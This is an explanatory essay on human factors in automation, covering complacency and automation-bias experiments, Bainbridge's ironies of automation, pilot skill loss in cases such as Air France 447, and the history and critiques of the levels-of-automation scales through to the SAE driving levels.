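People detected only about 33 per cent of the faults their system missed when it performed at a constant rate, compared with 82 per cent when it alternated between the two rates. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. A system that always catches 14 of 16 faults catches 87.5 per cent alone, and a person who finds a third of the rest brings the total to about 92 per cent. The alternating system catches only 72 per cent on average, but because its users kept checking it and found 82 per cent of the rest, the total comes to about 95 per cent.

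In a second experiment, 16 other people had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected failures well whether the system's reliability was constant or not. The problem in the first experiment was therefore competition for attention. The crew of Flight 401 were similarly busy with another task rather than idle. The result also complicates the advice to give bored operators more duties, because extra work may keep a person alert, as Fitts and his colleagues had argued, but still draw attention away from the machine.

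The faults were far more frequent than in an airliner, and the participants had little at stake. Rarer faults would probably make people check less, but pilots also have years of training and their own lives at risk.

### An experiment on automation bias in pilots

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied a related problem, automation bias, in professional pilots. They divided it into omission errors, in which people miss problems, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. Lawmakers later used the term "automation bias" in the EU AI Act.

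In an experiment published in 1998, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator with an automatic system that loaded new altitudes, headings and radio frequencies sent from the ground. A few times, the system loaded or carried out an instruction wrongly, although the correct information was available on the displays. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures.

The simulator also showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's other instruments were normal, and pilots had earlier told the researchers that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. Yet every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

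The false memories suggest that many pilots had treated the message as conclusive. A pilot could defend the shutdown, since a real fire may destroy an aircraft and the aircraft can fly on one engine. But a pilot who had weighed the evidence and chosen caution would not need to remember signs that did not exist. Telling some pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no difference. Pilots who felt personally responsible for checking the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the experiment cannot show that feeling responsible made them check more.

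The study had no group flying unaided, so it could not show how many errors the automation had caused. A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison, although with students. All the participants had instruments that they knew to be completely reliable, and some also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments.

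### Complacency or sensible sampling

Calling a missed failure complacency implies that the person should have checked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments of this kind had not shown that. A person monitoring several things cannot watch them all continuously, and it makes sense to look less often at a machine that rarely fails. Even someone who follows the best possible schedule will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to measure how often people look and compare that with how often they should.

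In a simple model, each look at the autopilot causes a loss c by taking attention from other work, failures occur at a rate λ, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed adds a loss k. A pilot who looks every T seconds notices a failure after T/2 seconds on average, so the average loss per second is c/T + λkT/2. This is smallest when T = √(2c/(λk)). If the autopilot fails one-hundredth as often, the ideal pilot looks one-tenth as often and takes ten times as long on average to notice a failure, so a slow reaction does not prove that anyone was careless.

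In the model, every second of delay is equally harmful, which is a poor description of an aircraft near the ground. Flight 401 took 160 seconds to descend from about 2,000 feet. Looking at the altimeter once a minute would have revealed the descent in time and taken little attention from the light bulb. No reasonable estimate of the autopilot's reliability justified checking the altimeter as rarely as the crew did.

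The 1993 experiment also produced a result that sensible sampling does not easily explain. People did no better at catching missed faults when the system consistently missed 7 of 16 than when it consistently missed 2 of 16. If they had been adjusting their checks to its reliability, they should have been much more watchful with the worse system.

Later researchers measured checking directly, as Moray and Inagaki had asked. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people a computer aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. They had worked out which readings a person needed to inspect to confirm each diagnosis, and they recorded which ones participants looked at. Participants generally checked too little, and those who checked least were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. A critic could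 reply that this standard may be too strict, because confirming every diagnosis is not always worth the time.

When Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, they treated complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention among competing tasks, rather than as laziness. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it. This view accommodates much of the objection about blame while keeping the finding that people check too little. It also suggests that telling pilots to be more vigilant is a weak remedy. Eastern already expected one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, but on Flight 401 the captain never told anyone to do it. A clear order for one man to fly and leave the light alone would have removed the competing task.

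## Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation

The pilots of Flight 401 would only have had to pull up if anyone had noticed the descent in time. Bainbridge was more concerned with operators who notice a fault but no longer know how to deal with it. She had studied how steelworks operators shared power among furnaces. She presented "Ironies of Automation" at a conference in Baden-Baden in 1982 and published it the next year, while at University College London. The paper is less than five pages long, including references. According to Strauch, about 1,800 works had cited it by November 2016, more than three times as many as had cited Wiener and Curry's article on flight-deck automation.

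Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what people expect. Companies automate a plant to depend less on its operators, but they still need the operators for the hardest part of the work.

### The argument step by step

Bainbridge began with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. Designers make mistakes too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems. She had little evidence for this empirical claim, though the rest of her argument does not depend on it. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, because plants report some errors more readily than others and experts disagree about who caused them.

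Designers automate what they know how to automate, which almost by definition leaves the rest to operators. Bainbridge's empirical claim was that the remaining tasks make a poor job, because they are an arbitrary collection that designers have done little to support. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from the automation requires manual skill, and Bainbridge argued that physical skills decline without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act. An operator who has only monitored the plant for months may perform like a beginner and make it oscillate. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the oscillation.

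Something similar happened in 2006 on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, in an accident that Strauch helped investigate. Two senior officers had given the automatic steering unsuitable settings, and the ship began to wander. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering and made the turns worse, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. The case fits Bainbridge's description of a bad takeover, but the mate's main problem may have been a lack of information rather than lost skill.

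An operator also needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge noted that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She thought operators would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. This problem could go unnoticed in the first automated plants because their operators had once run them by hand, but the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

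Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem if the supervisor is out of practice too. In 2010 a pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons of oil. Controllers in Edmonton, Canada, misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They thought a gap had formed in the flow of oil, and the supervisors they called in agreed. The controllers twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the break.

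The third requirement is an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time for this and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge drew a mostly logical conclusion from these claims. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and fewer other tasks than usual. If watching the automation has weakened their skill, they are less prepared when the work becomes harder.

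Bainbridge's other empirical premise was that people can't keep watch attentively for more than about half an hour, which overstated Mackworth's results. She added that making operators write down readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge turned last to computers that make decisions. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time to check it, and can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for that decision, so she concluded that the operator's task was impossible.

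This inference holds only where checking an answer is as hard as finding it. A dispatcher who could never calculate the cheapest route across an ocean can still see that a proposed route crosses closed airspace, but would probably not notice that a legal route wasted two tonnes of fuel. People can therefore catch some mistakes made by a computer that outperforms them, mainly those that break a rule they know or lead to a visibly bad result.

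Bainbridge also considered how operators feel about such work. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual control. She wrote that a boring job with great responsibility is one of the worst kinds, particularly when it gives people no chance to maintain the abilities it requires.

### The remedies and their limits

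Bainbridge recommended alarms, and if necessary "alarms on alarms", where someone must notice a rare fault quickly. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails, and too many flashing lights confuse people. Operators also will not watch a screen that shows the correct value beside the actual one if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can work out the correct value could do the comparison itself.

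Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. As Strauch recounts, the autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the aircraft entered a spiralling dive. It fell about 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

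Automatic shutdown works where stopping is simple and inexpensive, which rules out an aircraft in flight. For other systems, Bainbridge's advice depended on how much time there is. If a process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out the problem and shut it down manually. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary. She said engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the cost of failure is unacceptable. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses practised until they are automatic, but only if the training covers every category of failure.

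Bainbridge's most direct remedy for lost skill was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, which also gives them an up-to-date picture of the process. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and told them to provide simulators instead. But manual control in normal conditions gives operators little practice with faults.

Simulators can supply that practice. A simple one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. Nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, might require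 the most spending on training.

Companies have a financial reason to cut practice as automation improves. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that uses people and an automatic checker to find errors, and decides how much practice to pay for. In their example, a better checker raises the share of errors found from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, people find only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent under the worse checker. These percentages come from assumed values, not measurements, but the incentive is plausible.

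Bainbridge wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide at a pace and by methods they can follow. An operator who disagrees could then trace the reasoning back to the point of disagreement. This sacrifices some of the efficiency that justified buying the computer, and she gave no rule for how much to give up. Checking also takes effort, and she cited a 1980 talk by A. R. Ephrath about a system that performed worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

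Bainbridge was more hopeful about computers that help a person who stays in control, although the evidence was mixed. Ephrath and Laurence Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. This suggests that help is most useful when people are busy. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators would learn less about a process if the display was so clear that they never had to think about how the process worked.

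### Testing what airline pilots remember

Flying is a good place to test her claims about skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots for about five hours in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

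In the test of manual skill, the pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and then by hand without it. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised without either aid, but the group stayed on course almost perfectly during the arrival, when aircraft descend towards the airport. They missed about 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes by hand and 2 per cent on autopilot, though with so few pilots the difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble after breaking off a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

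The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, or when they had to deal with faulty instruments. The experimenters had secretly switched off the warnings that normally signal instrument failures.

| Task | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
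| Identify the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Compare a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all the speed readings were false | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. Nearly all of them said aloud that an instrument was behaving oddly, so the failures usually came afterwards, in working out what was wrong and acting on it. When the speed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times before they resolved the problem.

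About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when they used the flight management computer and 5 per cent when they didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. That is possible, but with 16 people the true correlation could reasonably lie between about 0.1 and 0.8, and some pilots may be less attentive at everything.

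These results support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than her claims about manual skill. They agree with a 1971 study in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their control skill but forgot procedures. Manual skill can still decline without practice, however. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did.

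A larger weakness of the simulator study is that nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. Casner's team inferred the loss of skill from what the pilots said about their early training. All 16 reported thorough training in radio navigation, so forgetting is a good explanation there. It is less certain for false instrument readings, because pilots who sometimes practised with them at their airlines did no better than the others, and perhaps few had ever been good at it.

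### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, five years before Casner's team published these results, the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 faced false speed readings over the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

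BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft rolled to the right, and the less experienced copilot took the controls and raised the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot said that they had lost the speed readings |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display became correct again |
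| 46 s | A stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min | The aircraft reached 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising height |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot who was flying mostly held it up. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched off that protection because they lacked reliable airspeed readings. None of the three pilots mentioned the stall warning.

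The crash matches much of Bainbridge's description. The automation handed over control because something was wrong, and within a minute the copilots had lost control of the aircraft. The captain came back without understanding the situation. The BEA noted that he would have had to question his colleagues about what had happened, and there was no time.

It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skill. Neither copilot had ever trained in the air to handle an aircraft manually at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. They had therefore never acquired much of the skill they lacked. Automation may still have contributed to this gap, since airlines left cruising to the autopilot and had little reason to teach pilots to do it by hand.

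The design of the warnings made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up. The flight director's bars also kept disappearing and returning, and may have guided him upwards.

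Pilots of less automated aircraft have made the same mistake. In 1974, the speed sensors on a Boeing 727 iced over near New York, and the crew responded to the false readings by raising the nose until the aircraft stalled and crashed. At first, Flight 447's pilots needed to make only small corrections to the roll to keep the A330 nearly level, and crews in earlier cases of lost speed readings had generally kept close to their flight path.

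### Practice requirements

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors. It responded to the general worry about manual skills with a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand. According to the American business aviation association (NBAA, 2013), the alert suggested doing so when the workload was low, including during cruising flight outside airspace with reduced vertical separation.

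This exception covers most airline cruising, between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, because aircraft there are separated vertically by only 1,000 feet and need automatic altitude control. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet. The advice could help pilots keep up their landing skills, but they have to practice for an emergency like Flight 447's mainly in a simulator.

A later FAA alert told airlines to include manual flying in their policies, ground training and proficiency checks, and listed the NASA simulator study as guidance. Gan and Gan report that government auditors found in 2016 that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight, and had little ability to determine how often they flew by hand. Without that information, the agency could not tell whether its advice was working.

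Binding rules cover kinds of practice that are easier to count. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

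The shift rule addresses only part of Bainbridge's concern. It keeps operators familiar with the control room, but because most shifts are uneventful, they can meet the requirement mainly by watching. The annual tests and exercises do more to preserve the skills and knowledge they would need in an accident.

Pilots can also have recent experience that does not prepare them for an emergency. One of Flight 447's copilots had flown the outbound leg to Rio partly to meet the recency requirement for his A330 and A340 rating. This kept his qualification current, but the qualification did not cover the emergency he faced on the return flight.

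### Later assessments and falling accident rates

More than three decades later, Strauch concluded that the ironies were still unresolved and would probably remain so as long as no system was free of faults. He pointed to three airliners whose crews had trusted the automatic throttle to hold their landing speed. A DC-10 landed too fast in New York in 1984 and ran off the runway. A Boeing 737 at Amsterdam in 2009 and a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013 slowed too much and came down short of the runway. The 777's airline had discouraged its pilots from flying by hand.

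He also pointed out, as Bainbridge had not, that automation can hide skills that were poor from the start. In 1994 a small airliner crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, after its captain let the speed fall too low. The captain had twice failed flight tests before passing on a second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Investigators who look only at the final flight could easily mistake a case like this for skill loss.

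Hollnagel and Dekker extended the idea of irony to training, procedures and design. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down, partly so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s and pilots would not need new training. The company did not tell pilots that the software existed, so they had little chance to learn how to deal with it.

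They also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address what critics call the substitution myth. She did not use the term, but she came close to the idea when she wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

The main reply to these warnings is that accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread. According to Strauch, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge wrote. After the San Francisco crash in 2013, the country had no major fatal passenger airliner accident until January 2025. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death for passengers had fallen from one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

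Some of the improvement clearly came from automation, including devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or aircraft, though engines, procedures, training and safety oversight also improved. European regulators encourage hand-flying, but EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) states that automation has contributed substantially to safety.

These figures refute the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but not Bainbridge's argument, which is about how people perform when automation fails. Suppose pilots of an older aircraft meet a serious failure on one flight in 1,000 and mishandle one failure in 1,000, so they crash once in a million flights. If automation reduces failures to one flight in 100,000, but pilots who lack practice now mishandle one in 100, they crash once in ten million flights. Flying is then ten times safer even though the pilots are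 ten times more likely to mishandle a failure.

In the same example, restoring the pilots' old skill would cut the remaining crashes by another nine-tenths. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the practice costs and how much risk it adds. Hand-flying is less precise than using the autopilot, so with passengers on board it makes sense to do it in quiet conditions and practise emergencies in a simulator.

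## The ten-level scale of automation, from undersea robots to AI agents

Bainbridge described what happens to people after a computer has taken over most of their job. Five years earlier, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had listed the ways a person and a computer could divide a single decision. Their list, a scale of ten levels of automation, was one table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page report for the US Navy on controlling undersea robots. The scale has stayed in use longer than the rest of the report, and engineers have since adapted it to cars and AI agents.

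### Robots at the end of a slow link

In the 1970s, oil companies and navies needed work done at depths that divers could not reach safely, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible needed a pressure hull and life support, which made it far more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew. The alternative was a teleoperator, a machine with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Its cameras already worked in less light than the human eye needs, but its arms were slower and clumsier than a diver's hands.

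The Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing an arm for an undersea vehicle with no cable to the surface. Radio waves fade within metres in seawater, so the vehicle has to send its signals as sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, the operator sees the result of a movement four seconds after ordering it. Operators facing such a delay tend to make a small move, wait to see the result, and then make another, so a job of 20 moves involves 80 seconds of waiting. Sound also carries little data. At 10,000 bits a second, one picture of 128 by 128 dots in 16 shades of grey takes six and a half seconds to arrive.

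A robot that did the whole job alone would avoid the delay, but Sheridan and Verplank wrote that nobody had "such devices or the understanding to build such devices". They instead proposed supervisory control, in which a computer on the robot could carry out short tasks by itself. The operator could then replace the 20 moves with one command and wait four seconds instead of 80.

T. L. Brooks built a system of this kind, called SUPERMAN, in Sheridan's laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave the unpredictable parts of a task to the person and the well-defined parts to the machine. To unscrew a nut, the operator placed the arm on it and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn and pulled gently. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated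 the cycle. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and the computer returned control to the operator.

The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on the controls, but taking over was awkward. In one mode, the operator steered by moving a second arm in the control room, which the robot's arm copied. While the computer was working, the two arms drifted into different positions, and the operator could not continue until they matched again. An operator's understanding of the work can also drift from its real state, and no instrument measures that difference.

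In a text published by HFES, the American human factors society, Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Only programming and intervening involve giving the machine orders. Sheridan and Verplank had already predicted in 1978 that better computers would replace some human functions and make greater demands on others.

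### One decision at ten levels

Suppose the vehicle has found a lost instrument on the seabed, and someone has to choose whether the arm should grip it by a lifting ring, a handle, the frame or a cable. The levels below follow the version that most later writers reprint.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing the grip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator studies the picture and chooses |
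| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists the ring, handle, frame and cable |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the ring and the handle |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests the ring, and the operator decides what to do |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It grips the ring after the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It grips the ring in 20 seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
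| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It grips the ring and reports this |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It grips the ring and answers if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It grips the ring and reports only what its program treats as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It grips the ring whatever the operator does |

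The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where an operator's failure to respond starts to count as approval instead of refusal. If the link to the surface breaks, a level 6 vehicle grips the ring, while a level 5 vehicle waits with its arm open. Signal delay also shortens the time the operator has to veto an action at level 6. The announcement takes two seconds to reach the ship and the refusal takes two seconds to return, which leaves the operator 16 of the 20 seconds to think.

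From level 7 upwards, the computer always decides, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale therefore uses a single number to describe both who decides and who is told.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the person's part and the computer's part. It broke each decision into steps, such as asking for options, finding them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and reporting the result, with arrows between the columns to show which steps depended on which. The short version lists only what the computer does. The top level has also changed. In 1978, the computer at level 10 did the whole job if it judged the job should be done, and told the person if it judged the person should know. The phrase about ignoring the human was added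 later.

The heading of the original table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing the grip. Recovering the instrument takes hundreds of these steps. Sheridan and Verplank's scale therefore covered much less than the four arrangements in the Fitts report, each of which covered a whole air traffic system. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

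### Four stages, each with its own level

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. Gawron, who copied the paper's table, notes that it reprinted the ten levels as levels of "decision and action selection". The scale therefore mainly describes the third stage.

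TCAS, the collision avoidance system in airliners, shows why the division is useful. When two airliners fly head-on at 450 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by a nautical mile every four seconds. At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach, when the aircraft are 12 nautical miles apart. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, when they are just under 9 nautical miles apart, it tells the pilots to climb or descend.

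| Stage | What TCAS does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sends radio queries to nearby aircraft about once a second and receives their heights | Fully automatic |
| Analysing it | Works out distances, closing speeds and the time left | Fully automatic |
| Choosing an action | Gives one command, to climb or descend | About 4 on the ten-level scale |
| Carrying it out | Leaves the pilot to fly the manoeuvre in most airliners | Manual |

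Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, which changes only the last row. A single number for the whole system would have to average a fully automatic radio with manual flying by the pilot.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model as a procedure. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then considers its effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer next considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong action. If any of these results are unacceptable, the designer changes the level and repeats the process. In the last row of the table, the autopilot would react faster than a startled pilot, but it would also carry out a mistaken command faster. The designer has to compare these effects, but the model doesn't provide the evidence for doing so.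 Researchers have tried to provide it through experiments on different levels of automation.

The third row also shows a limit of the scale. TCAS is at level 4 because it is designed to make suggestions that the pilot can ignore. But aviation rules require pilots to follow those suggestions unless doing so would be dangerous, so in practice they are closer to orders.

### What a level leaves out

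On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed the crew of a Russian Tupolev to climb and the crew of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft to descend. An air traffic controller had noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The two TCAS units had exchanged signals to choose opposite directions, so each command was safe only if the other crew followed theirs. The controller had no display showing the TCAS commands.

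Both aircraft had the same level at every stage, so the levels don't reveal this danger. Johnson and colleagues' main objection to levels was that they leave out this kind of dependence. They proposed that designers list what each party needs from the others. In the grip example, the operator needs to know the options, the computer's reasons and how reliable its choice is. The computer needs the operator's preferences and approval. If a designer then lets the computer choose without being asked, the list shows that the operator will no longer see the other options. For Überlingen, the list would include the controller, who needed to know about the TCAS commands.

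They also doubted that the levels are in order. A computer at level 3 chooses which options the operator sees. If the operator has no other view of the instrument, leaving the handle off the list may give the computer more influence than it would have at level 5 with a clear picture on the screen. This is a good objection to the lower half of the scale, but it is weaker for levels 5 to 7. The person must approve an action at level 5, can only veto it at level 6, and learns of it too late to stop it at level 7.

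The word "autonomy" causes further confusion because it can mean either working without help or being free from direction. A machine at level 6 may be able to do every part of a task unaided and still do only what its operator asked for. Autonomy also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues mention the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone to a shop for groceries.

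American military planners had meanwhile begun to use levels as goals for development. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and advised the Department of Defense to abandon the levels. The board, a committee of outside advisers, objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its work with the operator, and it disputed the assumption that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

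A surveillance drone is hard to place at a single level. Its autopilot may hold the course at level 10, while its planning software suggests a search pattern at level 4 and an analyst decides at level 1 whether a vehicle on the screen is a target. The average of the three is 5, which describes none of them. If the drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself, its planning changes from level 4 to level 10 mid-flight.

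The Defense Science Board proposed that designers record three things about each system: which tasks people and computers perform at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how that division changes during a mission; and what the design gives up, since a system tuned for expected conditions may handle surprises badly. This avoids averaging different tasks into one meaningless level. But for each task, the designer still has to record whether the computer suggests, waits for approval or acts, and the 1978 table already made those distinctions. The board's argument is sound against assigning one level to a whole drone, but weak against assigning one to a single decision.

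The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objected to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a line. He put them on separate axes and urged designers to aim for a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while its owner chooses the picture, adjusts the result and can take another. This combination works well when people can see a result and undo it. But a pilot 35 seconds from a collision who gains more control over the manoeuvre probably loses some of the benefit of the automation.

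### The defence of levels

Sheridan replied that critics expected the scale to serve a purpose he never intended. In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explained that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not. They had not offered the table as guidance for design. This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, which dealt with single decisions, but a weaker defence of the four-stage model, which its three authors did present as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

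Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model. He argued that researchers could simplify it in some ways, elaborate it in others, and treat it as a trade-off that depends on the overall "degree" of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level at one stage or also automates a later stage.

This gives a clear order in some cases. An airliner whose autopilot flies the TCAS manoeuvre is more automated than one whose pilot flies it, because automation is equal in the first three stages and higher in the fourth. The order is unclear between TCAS in an older airliner and a simple autopilot that holds altitude. TCAS does far more analysis but leaves the action to the pilot, while the autopilot carries out its own actions. Ranking them requires deciding how much each stage counts, and the model has no weights for the stages.

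Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, replied that such models had predicted human performance poorly. If they are right, the levels remain useful for describing a design but not for predicting its effects.

### From decisions to driving

The best-known descendant of the scale is a set of levels for cars that SAE International, an engineering society, first published in 2014. At level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car also handles its own failures in those conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

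Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* that these levels differ in where the car can drive itself, which parts of driving it does, and who steps in when it fails. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes who makes a single choice. The difference can be confusing because a level 2 car makes each small steering correction without asking, which would be level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, yet its driver is responsible for the whole journey.

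The SAE levels are useful to lawyers and manufacturers because they assign that responsibility, but they cannot ensure that anyone carries it out. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, a level 2 system, about ten seconds earlier, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for most of that time. Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that automated cars repeat serious design faults that human factors researchers had already found elsewhere. They quote Sheridan's complaint that the US road safety agency's levels for cars did not suit their context.

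SAE level 3 is the hardest case because it relies on a driver who is allowed to stop watching. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, questioned the rule that the car asks the driver to take over and then disengages after a suitable time. At 30 metres a second, a car that gives ten seconds' notice travels 300 metres before it disengages. If the driver has fainted, nobody is driving after that point. A car that slows down and stops by itself would be safer, but that ability is part of what defines level 4.

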